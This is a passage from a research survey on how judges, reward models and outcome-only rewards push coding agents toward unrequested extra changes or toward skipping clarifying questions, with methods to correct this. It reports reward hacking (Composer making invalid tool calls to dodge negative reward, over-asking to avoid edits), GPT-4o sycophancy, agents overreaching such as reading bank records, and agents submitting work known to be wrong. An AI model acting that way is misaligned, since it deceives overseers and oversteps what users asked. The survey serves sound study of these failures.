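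Model judges have changed in a similar way. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested whether padding one of two answers changed the judge's choice. Padding made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose an answer, but made five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, less likely to choose it, despite instructions to ignore length. Padding the better answer changed each of these five models' verdicts in more than 5% of cases beyond chance. Some of this may be sound judgment, because padding can make an answer less clear.

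Measured length bias varies with the judge and the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, but cautions against generalizing from it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that some judges of images and text strongly favor wordier answers.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes padding from completeness. When the extra length was only filler, three of the five judges still favored the longer answer, while Claude leaned slightly against it. When the longer answer was more complete, those four judges chose it between 88% and 100% of the time.

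An unrequested input check adds functionality, so it resembles the complete answer more than the padded one. A judge that penalizes filler could therefore still reward overreach.

### From longer answers to larger patches

Developers choosing between outputs for their own code don't seem to share model judges' preference for more extensive output. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected real choices between two models' outputs in code completion, code editing and chat, then had 13 model judges and reward models predict those choices. In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations of code and the developers preferred shorter ones. In editing, the developers wanted precise changes, while the judges gave less weight to clarity.

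In one editing example, the developer chose the version with less error handling and the judge chose the one with more. That is a single case, but broad validation was also one of the most common additions in the oversized repairs that Zhu, Lim and Kan examined.

The judges were especially poor at predicting choices between edits. Counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the two edits were swapped, the best judge matched the developer's choice just 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human annotators did better, with their majority choice matching the developer's 67% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs.

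There is also direct evidence that reviewers prefer small changes. The developers in Zhu, Lim and Kan's study nearly always found the smaller repair easier to review. However, raters won't always call the easier patch better, particularly if they don't have to review it.

Pull requests provide less direct evidence. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests tend to be smaller than people's and touch fewer files. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from Claude and Codex touch more files than those from other agents. The paper suggests that developers may be more willing to accept large changes from these two agents, but users may instead be giving them bigger tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show reviewers a small and a large pull request for the same task.

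There is even less evidence about initiative outside code. None of these studies had people compare an agent that kept to its instructions with one that also archived some emails or made an extra phone call. The idea that raters reward unrequested actions is therefore an inference from how they judge text and code.

### What a rater sees

A rater usually sees a finished result, often with the agent's own summary. For the date bug, one agent might report that `parse_date` now returns `None` for blank text. Another might add that it also made `format_date` and `parse_time` handle blank text. The second report sounds more thorough, and a rater who never opens the code doesn't have to deal with the extra changes.

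The wording of such a report may also influence judges. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) finds that cues in the prompt strongly affect how models judge code, even when the code doesn't change. A summary that calls a patch "comprehensive" could plausibly have a similar effect.

A rating given soon after an agent writes code can't reflect problems that appear later. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Among the functions and other named pieces of code that developers later removed, those added by agents had lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those added by people. This doesn't show that the agents' code was unnecessary, since projects that use agents may also revise their code faster.

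Other overreach leaves no trace in the result. An agent that read a user's bank records to plan a trip may produce the same itinerary as an agent that didn't. A reward model that scores only the itinerary can't penalize the intrusion.

Raters could catch more overreach if they also saw the agent's trajectory. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and Lin (2026) gave review agents the trajectories behind 339 implementations of 113 programming tasks. The trajectories were useful alongside the final code changes, although the benefit and cost depended on how the researchers presented them. The reviewers were looking for problems in the code, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would detect actions that exceeded a request.

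Judging only the result can also encourage underreach, because a confident summary hides a skipped check. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by expressing uncertainty. By the same logic, an agent that admits it didn't test a string of spaces could score lower than one that just says the bug is fixed.

### Training on users' reactions

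Users who keep working with the code learn more about it than a hired rater does. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers of coding agents mostly extract their feedback from old interaction logs and use it in later rounds of training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a faster process for its Composer model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor converts users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained model as often as every five hours.

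In tests comparing versions on real users, this training increased the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Neither fully measures scope, since an unneeded edit also stays in the codebase if nobody notices it.

The reward also pushed Composer toward underreach. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it couldn't lose points for an edit it didn't make. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous and to avoid over-eager editing, but the reward kept favoring questions past that point. They noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and they changed the reward. They say the rate would have dropped steeply otherwise.

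A similar loophole had appeared in Composer's tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will take on longer tasks and that users will therefore judge the complete outcome rather than each edit. They think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. Longer tasks may also hide overreach, because a user who returns after several hours has more changes to review and may miss one that nobody requested.

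In April 2025, OpenAI updated its chat model GPT-4o using several new signals, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI thought that several of the changes had contributed, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But it suggests that adding a preference score to an agent's reward could weaken whatever part of the reward was discouraging overreach.

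### Correcting for length

The simplest correction is to balance the preference data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. This worked well for the technical questions. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, fewer than before training. Simulated judges preferred them to the answers from ordinary preference training 57% of the time.

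The same correction helped much less elsewhere. On the open questions, it removed the correlation but left a reward model that predicted the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On the synthetic chat data, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes inside the network. They average the activations for padded correct answers and for concise ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction that represents length. They remove the component along that direction before the model calculates its score. This significantly narrowed the accuracy gap between padded and concise answers, both in the model that rewarded padding and in those that punished it, without significantly reducing accuracy on a general benchmark.

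Deducting points for length can shift the bias from length to overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted points for each token from a reward model's score. At the strongest setting, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41% while average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels without the deduction, so the deduction caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalizing length discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to score unhedged answers higher. An agent trained this way might shorten its final report by not mentioning what it hadn't checked.

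A survey of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it to another feature or overcorrecting.

### Scoring scope directly

Length is only a rough proxy for overreach. A more direct remedy is to give the judge a rubric, a list of questions to answer separately. For the date bug, the judge could check whether both kinds of blank text now return `None`, whether the patch changes any other function, and whether the request called for that change. Zhang and colleagues' authorization contracts separate completion from overreach in this way, but they are an evaluation method.

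In the earlier example with 100 pairs, suppose a scope question leads judges to choose the narrow patch in 60% of the 80 pairs where the extra checks are useless. The fuller patches then win 47 of the 100 pairs, and their reward lead of 0.20 becomes a deficit of 0.12. But if the reward model still can't distinguish useful checks from useless ones, it also penalizes the 20 patches whose extra checks prevented a crash. Training would then encourage underreach where the request called for those checks. To separate the two cases, the reward model needs information such as the user's request and the results of running the code.

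Judges may not follow the rubric reliably either. The 2026 judges reacted to length even after being told to ignore it. A developer who checks only the verdicts would miss some biases that could affect training, because training often uses the underlying score. Lukassen and colleagues also tested models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. In four of their tests, including one that rewrote an answer in an emotional tone, the typical model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict.

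Developers can also have a judge decide whether each patch is acceptable instead of comparing patches. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a model judge that does this. The developers tested it against engineers' verdicts on 244 patches, and the system discards any patch the judge rejects. If a training reward worked the same way, an acceptable narrow patch would earn at least as much reward as a fuller one.

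Another option is to train on cases where the right response is to do nothing. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a training set of 65,914 examples, of which 13,749 (21%) call for no edit. In 5,705 of these the user wants no change, and in 2,347 the user's intent is missing or ambiguous. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the validation checks and 0 otherwise. An unrequested edit can then score lower than leaving the code alone, which never happens if every training task requires a change. Too large a share of such examples, however, could teach the model to leave necessary edits undone.

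## Why single-episode rewards discourage clarifying questions

Cursor's Composer learned to ask too many questions because asking spared it the risk of a bad edit. Training environments modeled on SWE-bench discourage questions because they contain a repository and a grader, but no user who could answer.

If the agent puts a question in its final message, the episode ends, the grader tests the unchanged code, and the reward is 0. If it asks partway through, the harness can at most send a message to continue, so the agent has used tokens without getting an answer. In real use, a question helps only after the user replies, and by then a training episode of this kind is over.

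### Guessing versus asking

Suppose a user writes, "Make `parse_date` stop crashing on blank text." She may want the function to return `None` or today's date, and nothing in the repository indicates which. Both are equally likely, and the hidden tests accept only one. An agent that can write either version earns 0.5 on average by guessing and 0 by asking.

In a GRPO group of eight attempts, say six guess and two ask, and three of the guesses are right. Each right guess gets an advantage of about +1.29 and the other five attempts get about −0.77 each, so the six guesses average +0.26. The group also pushes the model toward whichever reading was right, but that effect tends to cancel out because the other reading will be right on other tasks. The push against asking doesn't cancel out, because a question never scores above zero.

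Developers can change this by adding a simulated user, a second language model that knows the intended reading and answers questions about it. Suppose its answer raises the agent's chance of success to 0.9, and the reward deducts a cost $c$ for asking. Asking then pays when

$$0.9 - c > 0.5$$

or whenever the cost is below 0.4. At a cost of 0.1, asking earns 0.8 on average. At a cost of 0.5, it earns 0.4 and the agent does better to guess.

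The penalty for asking, $c$, also determines how sure the agent should be before it acts. If the agent gives one reading probability $p$, acting on that reading earns an expected reward of $p$, so asking is better only when $p$ is below $0.9 - c$. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent should ask when it is less than 80% sure. With no penalty, it should ask when it is less than 90% sure, which many users would find tiresome.

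Including a few tasks with simulated users may not be enough to teach an agent to ask clarifying questions. If the agent can't tell whether anyone will answer, and an unanswered question ends the episode, then even with no penalty for asking, a question raises the expected reward only when more than 56% of such tasks have a user. A harness that offers a question tool only when someone can reply avoids this problem, because the agent can learn to treat the two situations differently.

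### How a guess becomes overreach or underreach

An agent that chooses today's date when the user wanted `None` has only misread the request, but one that guesses wrong about scope overreaches or underreaches. Suppose the user writes, "Our date code crashes on blank text. Please fix it." Her crash report mentions only `parse_date`, but `format_date` and `parse_time` have the same flaw.

If the agent repairs all three functions when she meant only the first, perhaps because another team maintains the others, it has overreached. If it repairs only the first when she wanted all three repaired, it has underreached, since it could have done the rest.

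Tests often favor the broader guess. A patch that repairs all three functions passes whether the tests cover only `parse_date` or all three. It can therefore earn close to 1 under either reading, which is more than the 0.9 from asking, even if the question carries no penalty. Adding a simulated user won't make the agent ask about scope unless the reward also penalizes the wrong scope, for instance through tests that require the other two functions to keep their old behavior.

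### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a similar argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why language models state falsehoods confidently. They call a grader binary if every response scores 1 or 0 and every abstention, such as "I don't know", scores 0. Under such a grader, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the right answer, because only an answer can score 1. They include requests for clarification among the responses that score 0.

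Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", including SWE-bench, use binary grading. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score admitting ignorance below giving an answer containing falsehoods.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than $t$ confident. With a target of 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. Guessing between `None` and today's date would score −1 on average, so the agent would do better not to guess.

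This removes the incentive to guess without creating one to ask, because a question and an "I don't know" both score 0. An agent trained this way might give up on ambiguous requests. Asking can score higher than giving up only if the episode continues after the question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguous requests. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones, a grader can't detect the mistake from the prompt and answer alone. Their point about binary grading still applies, because it covers any uncertainty about which answer the grader accepts. But it is a theoretical argument about scoring, and they didn't train a model to test it.

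### Raters who see only one turn

Preference training may also discourage clarifying questions. Raters typically judge only the model's next reply, and Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this leads them to undervalue questions. If a user asks about football without saying which sport, an answer that guesses the sport looks more complete than a question about which one the user meant.

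One proposed method lets the conversation continue before anyone judges the model's response. Each annotator answers the model's question, reads its next reply, and judges whether it gives the answer they wanted. The response that satisfies the most annotators ranks highest, and ties go to the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly. If two readings of a request are equally common, a direct answer satisfies half the annotators, while a good question can satisfy nearly all of them.

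Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this with simulated annotators and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions and were scored from 0 to 100 on how well their answers matched the ones users expected. For models that always asked a clarifying question first, preference training with an ordinary single-turn reward model changed the score by −0.6 to +2.4 points. When training judged the later turn instead, the score rose by 5.0 to 6.9 points.

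When the models could choose whether to ask, this training also made them ask more often. The model based on Llama 2 went from asking about 12% of the time to 56%. But it was not good at choosing when to ask. Its decisions matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

The results support judging later turns to get more useful questions from models. They don't establish that single-turn ratings are why models seldom ask clarifying questions, because no human raters compared questions with direct answers in these experiments.

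### How often agents ask

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) removed details, such as the name of the file to use or the threshold for a filter, from tasks that agents could at least partly complete with full instructions. The agents had a tool for questioning a simulated user, who supplied the missing details when asked about them and otherwise told the agent to use its judgment.

The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question, and how many percentage points its success rate rose when it had access to the user. Success means solving a task in at least one of three runs.

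| Model | Tool-use tasks: asked | Gain | Office tasks: asked | Gain | Coding tasks: asked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | +32 | 87% | +6.5 | 81% | +22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | +32 | 79% | +5.9 | 11% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | +26 | 18% | +4.8 | 12% | +4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | +21 | 32% | +4.2 | 0% | −1 |

Three of the four models rarely or never asked on coding tasks. That is what we'd expect if they had trained in many coding environments without users, but it could also be because they had less need to ask. A repository contains many clues, and agents could reliably infer the missing detail in 35 of the 100 coding tasks, compared with 20 of the 100 tool-use tasks. Still, GPT-5.2's gain of 22 points shows that some of the missing information was worth asking for.

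On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked so many more questions that each one contributed less than half as much as one of Sonnet 4.5's.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether how disruptive a question seems changes how often an agent asks. They added a note about the user to Sonnet 4.5's system prompt and ran the model 300 times on the tool-use tasks with each version of the note. When the note described a supervisor waiting in a live session to answer questions, Sonnet asked 266 questions. When it described a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed, Sonnet asked 124. With no note, it asked 186.

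Questions raised the average share of each task that Sonnet completed by 16.7 points with the busy executive and by 25.6 points with the waiting supervisor. The 142 additional questions it asked the supervisor therefore added 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the first 124. Sonnet seems to have dropped many of its less valuable questions when the user was busy, as it should under the inequality above.

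This change required no retraining, so a low rate of asking doesn't mean a model is unable to ask. But the notes contained instructions as well as a description of the downside of asking. In the supervisor version, the agent was told not to guess, and in the executive version, it was told to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the agent was weighing that downside and how much it was following instructions.

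### Asking too much and too little

An agent can ask often and still miss what it needs to know. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 coding and database tasks, most with three to five gaps that only a question can resolve. Some gaps are missing values, some are ambiguous requests, and others are contradictory instructions. Their score, Ask-F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps that those questions resolve:

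$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks one relevant question and guesses the rest has 100% precision and 20% recall, so it scores 33%.

With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the coding tasks in at least one of three tries. When it had to ask for the missing details, it solved 39% and 9%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5% on databases and from 67% to 2% on code. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.5, solved 27% of the database tasks and 32% of the coding tasks when it had to ask.

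These drops are partly due to the benchmark's design. A task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap, so an agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each one would resolve all four in a typical task only 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default. Gaps in everyday requests usually do less harm to the result.

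The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of 1.5 questions per coding task, though the tasks had an average of 3.6 gaps. Opus 4.6 asked 4.7, but only 26% of its questions were relevant. A reward for each question, regardless of relevance, would do little to improve Opus 4.6's questions.

Some agents submitted work despite evidence that it was wrong. Opus 4.6 did so in eight of the 20 database failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, even though it could have asked for help. Binary grading would encourage this, since a doubtful answer might still be marked correct, but there are too few cases to show that grading caused it.

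### When an answer still helps

Many gaps become visible only after an agent starts work. When Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions without inspecting the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. But an agent that waits to ask may already have built on a wrong assumption.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this effect on 84 of the LHAW tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026). They turned off the question tool and had the harness supply the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent normally needed with full instructions. The table shows the success rates on tool-use tasks, where a task again counts as solved if one of three runs succeeded.

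| Missing detail | Known from the start | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| The data or file to use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |

Clarifying the goal added 38 points at the 10% mark but only 4 at the halfway point. If each question carried a penalty equivalent to 10 points, asking about the goal would raise the reward early on but lower it by halfway. An agent that habitually asks late could therefore learn to stop asking, even in an environment with a simulated user.

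In Gulati and colleagues' coding results, agents succeeded 71% of the time when they were given the goal at the 90% mark, compared with 46% when they never learned it. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that an answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer. Each comparison rests on only about 20 to 30 pairings of a model and a task, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

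In a separate test, three models could ask clarifying questions at any point during 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Pu and colleagues measured much higher rates for the same three models on tasks from the same office benchmark, so how often a model asks depends heavily on the choice of tasks and the setup.

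### Before and after training

Trinh and colleagues blame training that rewards completed tasks and preferred answers for discouraging clarifying questions, but none of these studies measures how often the same model asks them before and after training on outcomes alone.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) provides the closest evidence, reporting that agents trained only on task success gradually became less proactive. Proactivity is not a count of questions, so the decline doesn't prove that the agents asked fewer. The build-repair agent at LinkedIn did use its help tool less after training, but that training included fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

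The evidence is better for a related behavior, refusing to answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested models on math problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce the models' refusal rate by more than 80%. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, the models recovered much of their earlier caution, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. An agent that stops recognizing missing information would presumably also ask about it less, but the experiment didn't test this, since the models had no one to ask.

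## Training agents to ask the right questions

During training, an agent can ask a simulated user questions, but it still has to learn which requests need a question and which question to ask. It learns neither very well from a reward for the final answer alone.

### A score for each question

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) trains models to answer questions about financial reports. In one example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. If the model replies "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the request. If it asks which period the user means, it learns the year and can give the right figure.

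Their method, CIGAsk, uses GRPO with a reward in three parts. The final answer earns between 0 and 1, depending on how many words it shares with the reference answer. Each question also earns a score for its information gain. To calculate this, a frozen copy of the model computes the probability of the reference answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it:

$$\text{IG} = \ln P(\text{answer with the reply}) - \ln P(\text{answer without the reply})$$

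CIGAsk limits the result to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3. If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the reward for the question is about 0.42. A vague question that leaves the probability at 20% gets no reward. If the request was already clear and the probability started at 90%, even a perfect reply could bring a reward of only about 0.03.

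The third part is a bonus that depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The answer score and the bonus arrive at the end of the episode and affect every token, as in ordinary GRPO. The information-gain score affects only the question it scores. CIGAsk also subtracts the average score of all the questions in the group, so training reinforces a question only if it was more informative than average. This part of the reward therefore pushes the model neither toward nor away from asking on average, and any such push comes mainly from the bonus.

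Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the simulated user, allowing up to three questions per attempt. They then repeated the training without the bonus, the information gain or both. The table shows the results on 1,952 test requests.

| Reward | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| No ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
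| No information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

When training rewarded only the final answer, the model rarely asked questions, even though a user was there to reply. Without the information-gain score, it still asked often, but its answers after a question were worse. Without the bonus, about twice as many of its questions failed, sometimes because the model made up a plausible reply instead of waiting for the user. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

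The scoring model also had to stay fixed. When the model in training scored its own questions, its answer score fell to 0.607, and it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues think the scores drifted as the model changed.

### Too many questions about clear requests

The fully trained model asked about 26% of the clear requests. Because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, roughly six in ten of the requests it asked about needed no question.

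The bonus may be partly responsible. Asking earns 0.6 more than staying silent on an ambiguous request and 0.3 less on a clear one, so the bonus favors asking whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in three. Scaling up the whole bonus wouldn't change that threshold. Doubling only the deduction for needless questions would raise it to one in two, though GRPO's rescaling of rewards makes both figures approximate. Li and colleagues didn't test this change.

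The choice of model matters too. With the same rewards, Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous requests and only 3% of the clear ones. The Qwen model also asked less often outside financial reports, seeking clarification on 6% and 9% of the questions in two general-knowledge sets.

### Informative questions and useful questions

Deng, Li and colleagues had proposed a similar reward in June 2026, in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, but the model being trained scored its own questions. They trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow a customer-service agent's work and decide after each tool call whether to question the user. Each question was scored as soon as the simulated user replied, by how much more probable the exchange had made the user's true goal.

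This method needs no ambiguity labels. Asking nothing scores 0, and a question that only adds clutter can score below 0. The simulated user gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions, because a more forthcoming one would have taught the model that vague questions work.

Deng and colleagues trained the model on retail tasks, then tested it with five agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the agents' average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. Most of the trained model's gain came from the airline tasks, where the success rate rose by 5.4 percentage points, or fewer than three additional tasks per agent.

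Rewarding questions based on a judge's opinion of their quality lowered one agent's success rate to 13.2%, from 15.4% without any questions. The information-gain reward raised it to 17.8%. Even when given the user's full goal, this agent succeeded only 18% of the time, so missing information accounted for few of its failures.

A question can be informative about the user but useless for the agent's decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers couldn't affect the choice, but asking when she needs to arrive could settle it.

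CLEAT measures a question's value by playing out the rest of the task with and without it. Starting from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the agent continues twice without an added question and three times after one. These added questions cover up to two missing details. The value of each question is the difference between the average task scores:

$$\text{value} = \bar{U}_{\text{ask}} - \bar{U}_{\text{proceed}}$$

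Suppose an agent fixing `parse_date` scores 1 and 0 when it proceeds without asking, and 1 and 1 when it first asks whether blank text should return `None` or today's date. The question's value is the difference between the average scores, 0.5. If the agent later learns to find the answer in the repository, it will score 1 whether or not it asks, and the question's value will fall to zero. CLEAT therefore keeps measuring these values throughout training. It also trains a small controller to predict them, and when the agent is in use, the controller adds a question only if the question's predicted value is positive.

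### Asking often and judging well

Huang and colleagues test agents on IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and complete instructions. They measure separately how often an agent asks and how well it judges when to ask. The ask rate is the share of vague instructions the agent asks about. Judgment accuracy is the share of all instructions on which it makes the right choice, which is to ask if the instruction is vague and proceed if it is complete. An agent that always asked would have a perfect ask rate but would be wrong about every complete instruction. CLEAT had an ask rate of about 86% and a judgment accuracy of about 84%.

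The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several other methods, including CollabLLM (2025), which rewards a reply for its effect on later turns in a simulated conversation. The comparison leaves out SpeakRL (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to combine reasoning, speaking and acting. The first two results in the table come from AskMind, a set of problems with missing information, and the last comes from IN3.

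| Training | Right answers | Every missing detail resolved | Right about whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 24% | 66% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 40% | 24% | 66% |
| Information gain, June 2026 | 43% | 26% | 67% |
| CollabLLM | 45% | 26% | 68% |
| CLEAT | 48% | 35% | 84% |

Ordinary GRPO hardly changed these results, which supports Li and colleagues' finding that a simulated user and a score for the outcome aren't enough. GRPO did help on a set of travel-planning tasks, raising the score from 27% to 42%, but CLEAT reached 64%. With the controller removed, the CLEAT-trained agent still scored 59%, so most of the improvement was in the agent itself.

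The comparison may favor CLEAT, since its developers ran it. Their version of CollabLLM learned from a fixed set of simulated conversations and didn't generate new ones as it improved. CLEAT also gave more right answers than its rate of resolving missing details would suggest, so it must have reached some of them through guesses or assumptions, which an outcome reward also reinforces.

### Questions for a coding agent

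Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions about software tasks and works alongside a separate coding agent. It reads a GitHub issue with some details missing and sends one batch of questions before the coding agent starts. GPT-5 plays the user and answers from the full issue.

Running the coding agent to test every batch of questions would make training too slow, so a judge model scores the questions as soon as CLARITI writes them. The reward is the average of four scores:

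- the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer
- the share that aren't generic or repetitive
- the share that the user could answer, based on the full issue
- the average importance of the information requested

Vijayvargiya and colleagues set the importance scores by estimating how strongly each kind of information was associated with the coding agent's success. Error messages had the strongest estimated association, though the estimates were too uncertain to establish the ranking. The judge checks the four scores in order and skips the later ones if a batch does badly on an early one.

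Because the scores are shares and averages, an extra question raises the reward only if it is better than the others on average. This discourages long lists, but it could also encourage the model to ask too little, since one excellent question scores as well as five of them. In one case, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer.

The table shows how many of 250 incomplete issues the coding agent solved with each source of questions.

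| Questions from | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after fine-tuning on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |

The agent solved 41.6% of issues when it was given them in full. CLARITI solved three more issues than GPT-5, so the two are about equal, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Of CLARITI's questions, 26% were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

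For both models, only about 37% of the questions had answers in the full issue. CLARITI's other questions would still have taken up a user's time. Training without the answerability score almost eliminated the benefit of asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's context.

### From simulated users to people

The simulated users in these experiments know what they want and nearly always reply, but real users may not know the answer or may give a careless one. Poor replies from a simulated user can also spoil the training. When Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model as CIGAsk's simulated user, the trained agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In eight conversations checked by hand, this simulator's reply matched the intended meaning only once. A 7-billion-parameter simulator matched it all eight times and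 worked nearly as well as GPT-4o.

The best evidence on real users comes from image generation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed 1 to 15 details from long image descriptions. They trained Qwen3-8B to recover the details by questioning a simulated user and then to write a full description. The reward was the share of missing details that this description included.

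In tests with simulated users, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the missing details, compared with 28% for the untrained one. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14% and 15%, so the improvement came from the questions rather than better guessing.

The researchers then ran 456 sessions with 76 people. Each participant looked at a target image, wrote a request for it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant trained on simulated users helped these people match the target more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time.

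The participants decided when the assistant should stop asking questions, so the study doesn't show that it had learned when to stop. During training, it had always asked one question per missing detail unless the user stopped first. When it could choose when to stop in the simulated tests, it usually asked fewer questions and recovered less. The participants could also look up most answers in the target image, but someone asking for a code change may not have decided yet what should happen to blank text.

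Pranav M R and colleagues also trained an assistant with simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering. They expected it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first, but with impatient users it recovered 66% of the missing details, slightly less than the 69% recovered by the assistant trained with patient users.

### Labels and the cost of a question

Each of these methods depends on information that isn't available in ordinary use. CIGAsk needs a reference answer and an ambiguity label, CLARITI needs the full issue, and the June method needs the user's true goal. CLEAT has to replay the same conversation several times, which a real user would be unlikely to tolerate.

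Developers can create ambiguity labels by deleting details from complete requests. But the agent then learns to notice the kinds of gaps that deletion produces, and real users may leave out different things. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with a measure of how much the model's sampled answers disagree, though they haven't tried it.

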